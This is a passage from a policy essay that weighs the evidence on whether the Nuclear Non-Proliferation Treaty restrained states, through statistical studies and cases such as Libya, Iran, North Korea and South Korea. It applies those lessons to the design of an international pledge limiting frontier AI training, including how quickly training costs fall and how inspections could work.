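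Jacques Hymans came to a similar conclusion by studying the leaders who did want nuclear weapons, whom he regards as unusual people driven by fear and pride. He attributes the treaty's apparent success mainly to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He argues that if the NPT had been what held states back, many more would have built weapons before most countries had joined it.

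A forecast that Potter describes gives some support for this. In 1957 American intelligence named ten leading candidates for nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, and expected Sweden to produce its first weapons in about 1961. None of those three had produced any when the NPT opened for signature in 1968, so something other than the treaty must have restrained them until then. But eleven years is not very long for a weapons programme, and the forecasters may have expected weapons too early.

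Etel Solingen examined nine states in East Asia and the Middle East and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, came before the states ratified the treaty. She argues that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment are less likely to start a weapons programme because they have more to lose from one.

Potter thinks Hymans and Solingen raise a fair question but rest their answer on too few cases. Between them they draw on 13 states, and he doubts these are suitable for testing whether the treaty had a small effect. A decision made before ratification also does not settle whether ratification helped the next government stick to it.

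The NPT may have worked less directly. Lawrence Scheinman wrote in 1990 that factors other than the treaty, such as domestic politics or limited technology, could explain a state's decision in virtually every case. He still considered the treaty necessary, though not sufficient, for nonproliferation because it changed the setting in which governments decided. Scott Sagan suggested that the treaty could do this by strengthening people inside a country who already oppose the bomb.

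A 13-country project led by Potter found some evidence for Sagan's suggestion. In Japan, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey and Ukraine, the treaty had strengthened officials and institutions that favoured abstaining. It seemed less central in Australia, Iran, Syria, Venezuela and Yugoslavia. This kind of influence requires a domestic argument about the bomb, which is unlikely in a country with no reactor or nuclear ministry.

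### Three kinds of member

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* divides the treaty's members into three kinds. The first is governments that never wanted the bomb, which join gladly because membership brings them technology and goodwill and doesn't change their plans.

Other governments want nuclear weapons but join the treaty reluctantly, because their allies press them to or because they fear becoming outcasts. Inspections, backed by the threat of sanctions or force, then stop them from building the weapons.

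The remaining governments inherited the treaty from predecessors who ratified it. They would like to leave, but they would have to expel the inspectors in full view of every country that might try to stop them.

The treaty restrains governments that want nuclear weapons, whether they signed it or inherited the commitment, but has no effect on those that never wanted them. Outsiders can't reliably tell the two apart, because governments that want weapons hide their intentions and innocent ones sometimes come under suspicion. A country can also move from one group to the other when its government changes.

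An invented example shows how badly this can distort a comparison. Suppose there are 180 states and the treaty has no effect. Thirty states want the bomb, and in any year a fifth of them, members and non-members alike, have a weapons programme. The other 150 never want the bomb and never have a programme. All 150 join the treaty, along with ten of the thirty. Suppose 30 of the uninterested states have reactors and hostile neighbours, so a researcher can't distinguish them from the states that want the bomb.

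| States the researcher compares | Members with a programme | Non-members with a programme | Apparent effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states | 2 of 160 (1.25%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | programmes 16 times rarer |
| States that look alike | 2 of 40 (5%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | programmes 4 times rarer |
| States that want the bomb | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | none |

The last row is correct, but a researcher could calculate it only by knowing what each government secretly wanted. Comparing states that look alike removes most of the error, but a treaty that does nothing still looks very effective.

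### What the statistical studies found

Researchers cannot rerun history without the treaty or assign membership at random, and CSIS thinks that no statistical method may be able to settle what effect the NPT had. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu surveyed 13 quantitative studies. Six reported a negative correlation between the treaty and proliferation, and the other seven reported mixed results or no significant relationship.

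The tally is hard to interpret. Selection alone would produce a negative correlation, as it does in the table, so the six studies that found one fit Betts's argument as well as his opponents'. The other seven may have found nothing because the treaty has no effect, or because there are so few weapons programmes that even a real effect would be hard to detect. The 13 studies are also far from independent, since they draw on much the same small set of programmes. CSIS cites work by Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan showing that recoding or adding a few events can change the conclusions of such studies.

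Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke published one of the better-known studies in 2007. According to Potter, they found that members were only slightly less likely than non-members to pursue weapons. They concluded that the treaty also spreads nuclear technology, which makes a bomb easier to build and offsets the treaty's restraining effect. An AI treaty that rewarded its members with chips and data centres would run a similar risk.

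An earlier study by Bleek found that signing the NPT made no difference to whether a state started a nuclear weapons programme. Among states that did start one, however, members were less likely to build a weapon. We would not expect this pattern if the treaty only attracted uninterested states, because they would not have started programmes. It could still reflect a milder form of selection if the governments that signed were less determined than those that stayed out.

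Fuhrmann and Lupu made the most serious attempt to deal with selection in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), which CSIS describes. They treated each country-year as a separate observation, so Brazil in 1980 and Brazil in 1981 counted separately. For each one, they estimated how likely the country was to ratify the NPT, and used this estimate and other variables as a proxy for how much its government wanted nuclear weapons. They then matched member country-years with non-member country-years that were very similar on these measures, and ran a regression on the matched sample.

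Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated that non-members of the treaty had a 6.65 per cent annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons, almost six times the 1.14 per cent for members. They also found that members were less likely to acquire weapons.

An "annual probability of pursuit" could mean the chance that a country starts a programme in a given year, or the chance that it has one running. The size of the numbers strongly suggests the second meaning. If members started programmes at a rate of 1.14 per cent a year, about 29 per cent would have started one within 30 years. That would be more than 50 of 185 states, while Bleek counts at most seventeen programmes among all states over the whole nuclear age. If 1.14 per cent is instead the share of years in which a member had a programme running, about two members would have had one at any given time, which is close to what happened. This is only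 a rough check, because the matched sample is not a cross-section of all members.

The distinction matters because a long programme is counted once for every year it lasts. In a sample of 300 non-member years, 6.65 per cent is about 20 years, and a single country could account for all of them. The estimate also can't show whether members started fewer programmes or gave them up sooner. Bleek's earlier result suggests that giving them up sooner may matter more.

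Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not measure everything that affects a government's desire for nuclear weapons. They calculated how large an unmeasured factor's effect would have to be to reverse their finding, and CSIS reports that it would have to be quite large. CSIS therefore treats the study as strong evidence that the treaty reduced proliferation, as long as the effects of unmeasured factors are modest.

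That reading is fair, but its proviso is hard to meet. The main factor missing from the data is how much each government secretly wanted nuclear weapons, and it is hard to think of a stronger influence on both whether a state joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme.

There could also be an error in the opposite direction. If membership gradually makes a government less interested in the bomb, comparing governments with equal interest leaves out that part of the treaty's effect. Nobody knows how large either error is. At most, one can reasonably conclude that the NPT probably restrained some states that might otherwise have gone further, but by less than the sixfold difference suggests.

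Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) uses declassified documents and new data on membership and weapons pursuit to explain why the treaty has lasted so well with so few of the usual features of an effective institution. In an article from the same year, using data for 1968 to 2010, he found that members were more likely to pursue weapons when more violations had occurred recently.

Kaplow's finding counts against the idea that members never wanted the bomb, since such states would have little reason to react when others cheated. It suggests that some members' promises depended on other states keeping theirs. But a violation can also make the violator's neighbours less safe, and they might then want weapons even if no treaty existed.

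### States that never came near a programme

None of these estimates is much use for judging the treaty's effect on a state like Lesotho, because a matched comparison needs non-members that resemble the members, and hardly any poor, non-nuclear states are outside the treaty today. By the early 2020s only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan had never joined. Only South Sudan resembles a typical incapable state, and it has no weapons programme.

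The earlier decades allow more comparisons between members and non-members, because some poor countries joined late, Tanzania and Zambia only in 1991. In 1980 Lesotho was a member and Zambia was not, but neither had a weapons programme, so comparing them shows no effect from the treaty. The difference that Fuhrmann and Lupu found between members and non-members must come from countries where a programme was a real possibility.

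Applying their average to every member would therefore be a mistake. The gap between 6.65 and 1.14 per cent is about 5.5 percentage points. If that gap held for the 160 or so members that never came near a programme, the treaty would have been keeping about nine of them from running one at any given time. One or two of the richer states, such as Finland or Belgium, might be such cases, but nine is very hard to believe.

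The treaty could still have affected weaker states by changing what their governments regarded as normal. Müller and Schmidt, whom Potter quotes, trace such a change to 1961, when the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that states that became independent after that date saw being non-nuclear as part of being a good citizen of the world. The new norm had less influence on older states, which had grown used to the idea that a country was entitled to whatever weapons were standard at the time.

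Part of their evidence is that the share of the world's states with any nuclear weapons activities shrank after 1960. But dozens of colonies became independent in those years, and very few of them could have built a bomb. If 15 of 100 states have weapons activities and 50 new states without any are added, the share falls from 15 to 10 per cent even though no state has given anything up. The Irish resolution also came seven years before the NPT, so if it did change how new states thought about nuclear weapons, many of them already thought that way when they signed the treaty.

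## When a state gains the means: whether an early promise still holds

The NPT's weakest members, such as Lesotho, still could not build a nuclear weapon, so they have never had to choose between keeping their promise and building one. States that cannot train frontier AI models may face a similar choice much sooner, because training a model of any given ability costs less each year.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

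Suppose that a company spends $1 billion this year on training a frontier model, and that a government has $10 million for a training run. At the chip rents assumed earlier, those sums buy roughly 5 x 10^26 and 5 x 10^24 operations, so the government is short by a factor of 100. If the cost of matching this year's model falls threefold a year, the government can afford it after t years, where 3^t = 100. That gives

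t = ln 100 ÷ ln 3 = 4.2 years,

or 2.6 years if the cost falls sixfold. The government doesn't have to raise its budget or invent anything, but it does need people who know the methods that other developers have worked out in the meantime.

The threefold rate is close to an older estimate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year.

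The sixfold rate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. They used results from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Within families of models trained in the same way, capability rose by 0.168 points each time the computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). They also found that better methods and data would have added 0.297 points a year at the frontier even if nobody had used more computation. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate is weak because the 0.168 comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, which separately imply factors of four, five and twenty.

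Anson Ho has since raised his guess. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, he puts the saving at about tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. The government in the example would wait two years at tenfold, 6.6 years at twofold and 14 months at fiftyfold. He calls the evidence shoddy, mainly because companies seldom publish how much computation they use. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at models that reached a level of capability with less computation than any earlier model. At 60-fold a year, the wait is just over 13 months.

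All these rates measure operations, but a finance ministry has to budget in money. Chips also get about 1.3-fold cheaper each year, according to a decomposition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. That would cut the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4. But the price of renting them could rise instead. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, highlights in his newsletter an argument that computing power might become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years. A tenfold rise would add about two years to the wait at the threefold rate and 1.3 years at the sixfold rate.

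OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. In January 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), beat GPT-2's test score with a three-hour run that cost about $73. The cost of reaching that score had fallen about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a government that could pay only a hundredth of a model's training cost would be able to afford it in about five years.

GPT-2 is tiny, though, and better methods may improve efficiency more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 x 10^16. If that pattern is general, some of the apparent yearly progress comes from the leading companies'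 growing budgets, and an entrant with a small budget benefits less. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations. A $10 million run is about five million times larger, so the objection applies more to a university department than to a government ministry.

A late entrant can also take a short cut through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019 that kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's ability with 3 per cent of the computation. If somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), a government can download them, and a pledge about training does not cover that.

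Two to five years is a reasonable guess for the government in the example, but it could easily be too low or too high. Even five years is short for a treaty, since the NPT's members waited 25 years before deciding whether to keep it.

### Fixed and moving limits

By the time the government can train a model as good as this year's, the leading models will be more advanced. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the cost of the leading run grows 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the leading run would cost about $9.5 billion after 2.6 years, or $39 billion after 4.2 years. Perhaps nobody will pay $39 billion, but Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing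 in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this spending was for running models rather than training them.

Better methods have two effects, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). An access effect brings a given capability within reach of smaller budgets, and a performance effect lets the same budget buy more capability. The big spenders therefore reach each new capability first, and everyone else reaches it later.

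Whether a later entrant ever comes up against its own promise depends on what the promise forbids:

| What the pledge forbids | Cost of the smallest forbidden run | When a $10 million budget reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching this year's $1 billion model | falls 3- to 10-fold a year | after 2 to 4.2 years |
| Using as many operations as that model took | falls 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year | after 10 to 18 years |
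| Using more than a tenth of the operations in the largest run so far | rises about 2.4-fold a year | never, on a flat budget |

The 1.6 in the middle row comes from *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which estimates that the price of an operation fell roughly tenfold between 2019 and 2024.

Treaty drafts usually use the kind of limit in the middle row, because inspectors can count operations more easily than they can measure capability. The cost of reaching such a limit falls only as chips get cheaper, not as methods improve. If the limit were set at 5 x 10^26 operations, the government in the example could match this year's frontier model in about four years without breaking its pledge.

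In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that a limit on training operations has to come down as training methods improve. He works at MIRI, whose proposed ban begins at 10^24 operations. If better methods cut the operations needed threefold each year, that limit would have to fall to 10^22 within 4.2 years, and a run of that size costs about $20,000. By then, a state that had promised to forgo a ministry's project would have to police its students' training runs. Barnett also expects limits on operations to fail altogether at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He therefore wants restrictions on some AI research as well.

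A limit can also rise with the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers rules for any model within a set distance of the largest one to date, such as a factor of ten, though for reporting duties and not a ban. A state with $10 million would reach such a limit only if its budget grew more than 2.4-fold a year. If its budget tripled every year, it would reach the limit after about ten years, when it would be spending more than $800 billion.

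A promise not to train "frontier" models may never restrain a poor state, even after it has the means to train everything that worried the drafters, because the frontier keeps advancing. This is tolerable if the danger comes only from whoever is furthest ahead. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when it is four years behind the leader, unless companies and governments have better defences by then. That possibility is the best argument for letting the limit rise with the frontier.

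### Buying the means or sharing them

Rich governments do not have to wait for costs to fall. In November 2025 the United States authorised two Gulf companies, G42 in the Emirates and the Saudi state-owned Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second, about 2.5 times the rate assumed for an H100, 35,000 of them could complete a run of 5 x 10^26 operations in about five and a half months. Construction can also be quick, since the fastest plan Finke cites for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows twelve months.

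India has spread its money more widely. Its government approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI mission in 2024 and had some 38,000 chips available by the end of 2025. The chips are of different types and belong to several cloud companies, and start-ups and researchers share them at subsidised rates, so India could hardly have used them all to train one model. But it had gone from almost no public AI computing to a respectable amount in under two years.

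A state that buys the chips it needs to train frontier models remains dependent on its supplier, at least for a while. Chips age quickly, and the American government can refuse the next export licence. Saudi Arabia's capability in 2026 is therefore partly under American control.

Mid-sized economies could also pool their resources. Adrien Abecassis of the Paris Peace Forum (not the MIRI researcher with the same surname) and colleagues propose a joint programme for "AI bridge powers", countries with significant AI expertise that are too small to stay at the frontier alone. They count 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries other than the United States in October 2025, against 1,079,000 in the United States. If all 79,000 ran one job continuously, they would complete 5 x 10^26 operations in about six months. The European Union also plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised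 chips each by 2027.

The proposal is more convincing about chips than about researchers. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes anyone born elsewhere who has spent a career in California, and such people may not want to move back. Abecassis and colleagues also accept that the partners would need to invest much more to keep up as the frontier advances.

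The case for the programme is that countries without frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can withdraw, or do without and fall behind. A later government could use the same argument against a restraint pledge. If a Canadian prime minister signed a pledge in 2027, a successor would have to answer that argument.

Pooling also creates a gap in the usual wording. A state that promises not to conduct or permit frontier training on its territory could still pay for a share of a cluster in another country without breaking the promise. NPT negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when the United States proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. The United States eventually dropped the proposal, and Article I of the treaty forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes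 a group of states. An AI pledge would need to cover paying for, staffing and receiving the results of a joint training run.

### Libya

Once a state has the means, an old promise might stop it from trying. If it doesn't, the promise might help others discover the attempt, or give them legal grounds to act on what they discover. Libya had little prospect of building a bomb when it signed the NPT, and its promise had a different result in each of these three respects.

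Libya signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1968, under King Idris. Muammar Qaddafi overthrew the king in September 1969 and, by most accounts, sent his deputy to Beijing the following year to ask whether China would sell him a nuclear bomb. China refused. Qaddafi could have left the treaty unratified, but he ratified it in 1975, apparently because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply a research reactor. Libya's safeguards agreement took effect in 1980.

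During the 1980s Libyan scientists carried out small, undeclared experiments with uranium at the reactor site. Qaddafi made a more serious attempt from the mid-1990s. His officials bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which also supplied drawings of a weapon. In March 2003 Libya opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. That October the authorities diverted a German-owned ship that was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December, when much of the equipment was still in its crates, Qaddafi announced that he was giving up the programme.

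Libya's promise did not prevent it from trying to build nuclear weapons. It may have slowed the effort, because legitimate suppliers would sell to Libya only under safeguards, and the black market was expensive and unreliable. Libya's shortage of engineers probably slowed it more.

Inspectors visited the reactor for two decades and missed the undeclared work. British and American intelligence services exposed the programme by getting inside Khan's network.

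The treaty was most useful at the end. The IAEA's board found Libya in breach in March 2004 and reported it to the UN Security Council, but only for information, since Qaddafi was already cooperating. CSIS points out that the agency could then oversee Libya's return to compliance. Without the treaty, British and American officials would have had to invent a procedure and persuade other governments to trust it. But Qaddafi had negotiated because he wanted an end to sanctions that other governments had imposed over terrorism, not because of the breach. He may also have feared an invasion like the one Iraq suffered in March 2003.

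Libya is also an imperfect example of a government bound by its predecessor. The previous government signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Qaddafi himself chose to ratify it, at a time when he wanted a nuclear weapon.

### Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea

Iraq signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 1 July 1968, about two weeks before the Ba'ath party seized power, and the new government ratified it the following year. Inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site but saw only the buildings that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, according to CSIS, investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium; 25 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Most of the uranium was imported research reactor fuel, held under safeguards, that Iraq had planned to divert. Experts later judged that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

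NPT membership protected Iraq for a time. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council condemned the attack and noted that Iraq belonged to the treaty and had accepted safeguards. Iraq's government wanted the bomb, but its clean record under weak inspections gave it a legal defence. Ten years later the Council condemned Iraq for breaching its safeguards agreement, but by then Iraq had lost a war over Kuwait, and the inspectors got their sweeping powers from the ceasefire terms.

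Until 1991, the IAEA mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct. Its board then affirmed that inspectors must also check whether those declarations were complete, which means looking for undeclared material and buildings. In 1997 the agency added a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. Joining is voluntary, and CSIS counts 133 countries that have done so.

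Syria joined the NPT in 1969 and later began building a reactor at Al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, without telling the IAEA. The agency's inspectors learned of the building only after Israel destroyed it in 2007. In 2011 they concluded that it had very probably been a reactor, and the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which did nothing. The promise neither prevented nor exposed the attempt, and although it supplied legal grounds for action against Syria, no government managed to use them. It did help later, by giving the government that replaced Bashar al-Assad an easy way to show that it had broken with him. In 2025 that government agreed to let inspectors visit the suspect sites.

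Iran ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic inherited the commitment. An exiled opposition group revealed two secret sites in 2002. From 2003 onwards, the IAEA's reports described the programme in more detail than any exile group could have provided, and other governments could hardly dismiss them. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its work on weapon design in 2003 because of the scrutiny that followed the exposure. If they were right, exposure led Iran to stop some of the work that its promise alone had not prevented.

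Iran is also the strongest case that an early promise gives other states legal grounds to act. The IAEA's board found it in breach in 2005, and Russia and China voted for UN sanctions the next year, which they would have been much less likely to do against a state that had promised nothing. Iran still kept enriching uranium. It accepted limits in a 2015 deal and exceeded them after the United States abandoned the deal in 2018. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, and the next day Israel began bombing its nuclear sites without Security Council authorisation.

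In North Korea, inspectors did expose the cheating. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, when its reactor at Yongbyon was already under construction, and put off inspections until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. In early 1993 the inspectors asked to see two more sites, and North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the treaty.

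These five governments are on the list because they broke their promises, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often such promises hold. CSIS points out that a government leaves no trace if it considers a programme but drops the idea because it expects inspectors to catch it. The cases are better evidence of how well the treaty exposed violations and enforced its rules, which it did best when inspectors had broad access and the great powers agreed.

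### Leaving the treaty

North Korea gave the required three months' notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993. After talks with the United States, it suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier.

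Many governments rejected this reasoning, and according to Finke, the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The dispute made little practical difference. North Korea had already expelled the inspectors, it kept the plutonium it had made as a member, and the Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, after missile and nuclear tests.

Even an agreement with no exit clause might not hold a state that later gains the means to train frontier models. Finke cites the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances. The change must be one that the parties did not foresee, it must undermine an essential basis of their consent, and it must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Finke thinks the most likely example in AI is a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic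 chance of overtaking the members.

A state that later gains the means to train frontier models might instead argue that it agreed to the pledge because it had nothing to give up, and that keeping the pledge now means forgoing an industry. The argument is weak, since the reason to ask such a state for a pledge is that it may one day have the means. The drafters could weaken it further by saying so in the treaty.

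They could also deal with North Korea's manoeuvre. A suspended withdrawal notice should lapse, so that a state that changes its mind again has to start from the beginning. A state that leaves should have to return or shut down any chips it received as a member. Inspections should continue until it has done so, whereas the safeguards agreements that the NPT requires last only as long as membership does. A departing government might ignore these duties, but other states would then have a clear breach to act on.

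### South Korea and the use of pressure

In the early 1970s President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons programme after the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. His officials arranged to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. South Korea had signed the NPT in 1968 but had not ratified it.

Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, pressed it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and South Korea did so in April 1975. South Korea kept its French contract for a reprocessing plant for about nine more months. American officials then threatened to withhold credit for a power reactor and warned that the plant would endanger the whole alliance, and South Korea cancelled the contract in early 1976.

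Park still wanted the plutonium plant after South Korea ratified the treaty, which does not fit neatly with Solingen's view, reported by Potter, that the country had chosen to stay non-nuclear before ratification. Nor does the timing show that ratification restrained him, because it took American threats to do that. The treaty may have made the threats easier to justify, since Washington was asking an ally to keep a promise rather than accept a new restriction. American officials, not inspectors, had noticed the programme.

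Much later, in 2004, South Korea adopted the Additional Protocol, an inspection agreement that required it to declare more of its past research. It then admitted that its scientists had once separated plutonium and enriched uranium, both in tiny amounts, without reporting it.

American pressure worked on South Korea because it depended on the United States for troops, loans and reactors. The United States had much less to withhold from Libya and North Korea. States that have built their AI industries on American chips will be dependent in the same way as South Korea for as long as they need to keep importing them.

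A promise may also gain support at home. Potter describes Maria Rost Rublee's research on Japan and Egypt, in which the commitment to the NPT "grew legs" as it acquired officials, budgets and influence in government. This takes some years, and the officials need work to do. An AI regulator that starts work before its country has an AI industry might have enough standing to object when a minister proposes a national frontier model, but it might have less if the industry is already established.

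### Light inspection for states with little to inspect

The IAEA introduced the small quantities protocol in the early 1970s because it did not want to send inspectors to countries with only a few grams of nuclear material in a hospital. A state qualified if it had no reactor or similar facility in use and its stocks were below certain limits, such as ten tonnes of natural uranium. The protocol suspended routine inspections and the opening inventory of nuclear material. The state still had to tell the agency if it exceeded the limits, and to give six months' notice before it put material into a new facility.

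About 100 states, more than half of the NPT's non-nuclear members, have such a protocol. It makes good sense for nearly all of them, because it spares small governments paperwork about material they do not have.

The original protocol was flawed because the IAEA could not check whether a state qualified, having suspended the inspections it would have needed to do so. The limit of ten tonnes of natural uranium was also significant, since the IAEA regards that amount as enough, after enrichment, for one weapon. The protocol relied on a state's word even though the agency, after Iraq, had stopped doing so elsewhere.

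The matter became urgent in 2005, when Saudi Arabia applied for the protocol. Western governments asked it to accept fuller inspections voluntarily, and it declined. The IAEA's board approved the application in June because Saudi Arabia met the conditions, then tightened the rules in September. Under the revised protocol, a state must submit an opening inventory, tell the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility, and admit inspectors if the agency asks. A state that has or plans a facility no longer qualifies.

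The agency had to ask each state that held the old protocol to accept the new rules, and around twenty still had not done so by the mid-2020s. Saudi Arabia, where the old protocol took effect in 2009, was one of the states that kept it. In the following years the kingdom announced plans for a fleet of power reactors and began to build a small research reactor. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia would get a nuclear bomb as soon as possible if Iran did. The kingdom gave up the protocol only at the end of 2024, when it was preparing to fuel the research reactor.

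For almost sixteen years Saudi Arabia, a rich country with nuclear plans and an openly conditional promise, had inspection terms meant for countries with no nuclear activity. The terms suited it at the start, but no clause ended them when its plans changed. Nobody has shown that Saudi Arabia hid anything.

Such rules are hard to tighten later because members come to regard the old terms as their right. Potter reports that Egypt and South Africa objected when exporting countries wanted to sell nuclear equipment only to states that had accepted the Additional Protocol. Both countries saw this as a restriction on the peaceful use that the treaty had promised them.

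An AI treaty would face the same pressure to excuse Moldova and Sierra Leone from most inspections, and probably should. But AI leaves much less time to notice a change. Between two annual reports, a state could build a cluster in four months, as the fastest builders have done, and use 35,000 GB300s to complete a run of 5 x 10^26 operations in another five and a half months.

The exemption should therefore end without requiring anyone's consent. Full inspections could begin once a state had received more than a set number of chips, according to sellers' records. Those records would miss smuggled chips, so the inspectorate would also need to keep its right to visit at short notice while routine inspections were suspended. Every exemption could also expire after two years unless the state reapplied, since the $10 million government would have to wait about that long if Ho's tenfold guess is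 right.

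## How promises from weak states affect capable ones

A promise that changes nothing in the country that makes it might still affect what other countries do. If Moldova, Lesotho and 150 other states renounced frontier training, the United States and China might find it harder to continue their own.

### The norm argument

If more and more states promise not to train frontier models, those that haven't promised will stand out, and allies, journalists and voters will ask their leaders why. A capable state that still refuses will then lose something, such as goodwill abroad or help with other negotiations. If it expects to lose more by refusing than it would gain from training, it will join.

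The argument depends on how much each promise adds to what a capable state loses by refusing to stop training. In an invented example, continued training is worth 100 to that state. Each promise by another capable state adds 3 to the loss, because that other state could resume training or withhold something valuable, and each promise by an incapable state adds 0.1. Promises from 160 incapable states alone make the loss 16, and promises from 29 other capable states alone make it 87, so the state keeps training in either case. If both groups promise, the loss is 103 and the state gives in. The incapable states' promises change the decision only because the other capable states' promises had already brought the loss close to 100.

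In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how this kind of pressure builds. Campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour. Once a critical mass has adopted it, other governments follow quickly, even if their own citizens aren't asking for it, because their leaders want to fit in and earn respect. They call this rapid spread a norm cascade, and the point at which it begins the tipping point. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between 1848, when the first American convention on women's rights was held, and 1930, and some 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years.

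Finnemore and Sikkink found that norms rarely tip before a third of all states have adopted them. A third of the UN's 193 members is 65 states, and states that could not train frontier models could supply that number on their own. But some of the adopters must also be critical states, those without which the norm would fail in its purpose. France and Britain were critical to the landmine ban because they made landmines, while countries that neither made nor used them were not. Not every critical state has to join, since the landmine norm spread even though the United States refused.

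On this test, Moldova's promise would count towards the required third of states but could not meet the other condition, that critical states take part. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela when it backed the landmine ban. Some states that could not train frontier models might therefore qualify as critical, though few have a leader of Mandela's standing.

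Finnemore and Sikkink offered these conditions as tentative hypotheses, and women's suffrage is an imperfect model for a training ban. Each country that adopted women's suffrage changed its own elections, so other countries could see that it was serious and what happened as a result. When a country that cannot train frontier models renounces training them, other countries have nothing to observe. Finnemore and Sikkink also expected norms to appeal most to governments that are insecure about their international standing, and the US and Chinese governments do not fit that description well.

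### Argentina, Brazil and the Treaty of Tlatelolco

Argentina and Brazil, which had the most advanced nuclear industries in Latin America, spent decades surrounded by weaker states that had renounced nuclear weapons. The region's governments signed a treaty banning the weapons in February 1967 at Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City. By January 1989 it was in force for 23 states, according to Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, but not for Argentina or Brazil.

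Under Article 28, the treaty would bind a state only after every country in the region had ratified it and the outside powers had accepted two protocols, unless the state waived these conditions. Most states waived them. Brazil and Chile ratified the treaty without waiving them, Argentina signed but did not ratify, and Cuba did neither. This left about half of the region's territory and population outside the treaty (Carasales, *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement*, 1995). Argentina and Brazil also maintained that the treaty allowed peaceful nuclear explosions, and both built uranium enrichment plants outside international safeguards.

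Relations between the rivals Argentina and Brazil, both then ruled by generals, began to improve in 1980, when their presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. The countries had settled a dispute over the Paraná River the year before. Progress was slow until civilian presidents took office, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. The two presidents visited each other's enrichment plants, and each government told the other about its success in enriching uranium well before telling the public.

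Their successors turned this trust into law. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. With Chile, they then persuaded the Tlatelolco members to amend the treaty's inspection rules, and all three countries joined fully in 1994. Cuba was the last to join, in October 2002, and NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, lists all 33 states in the region as parties.

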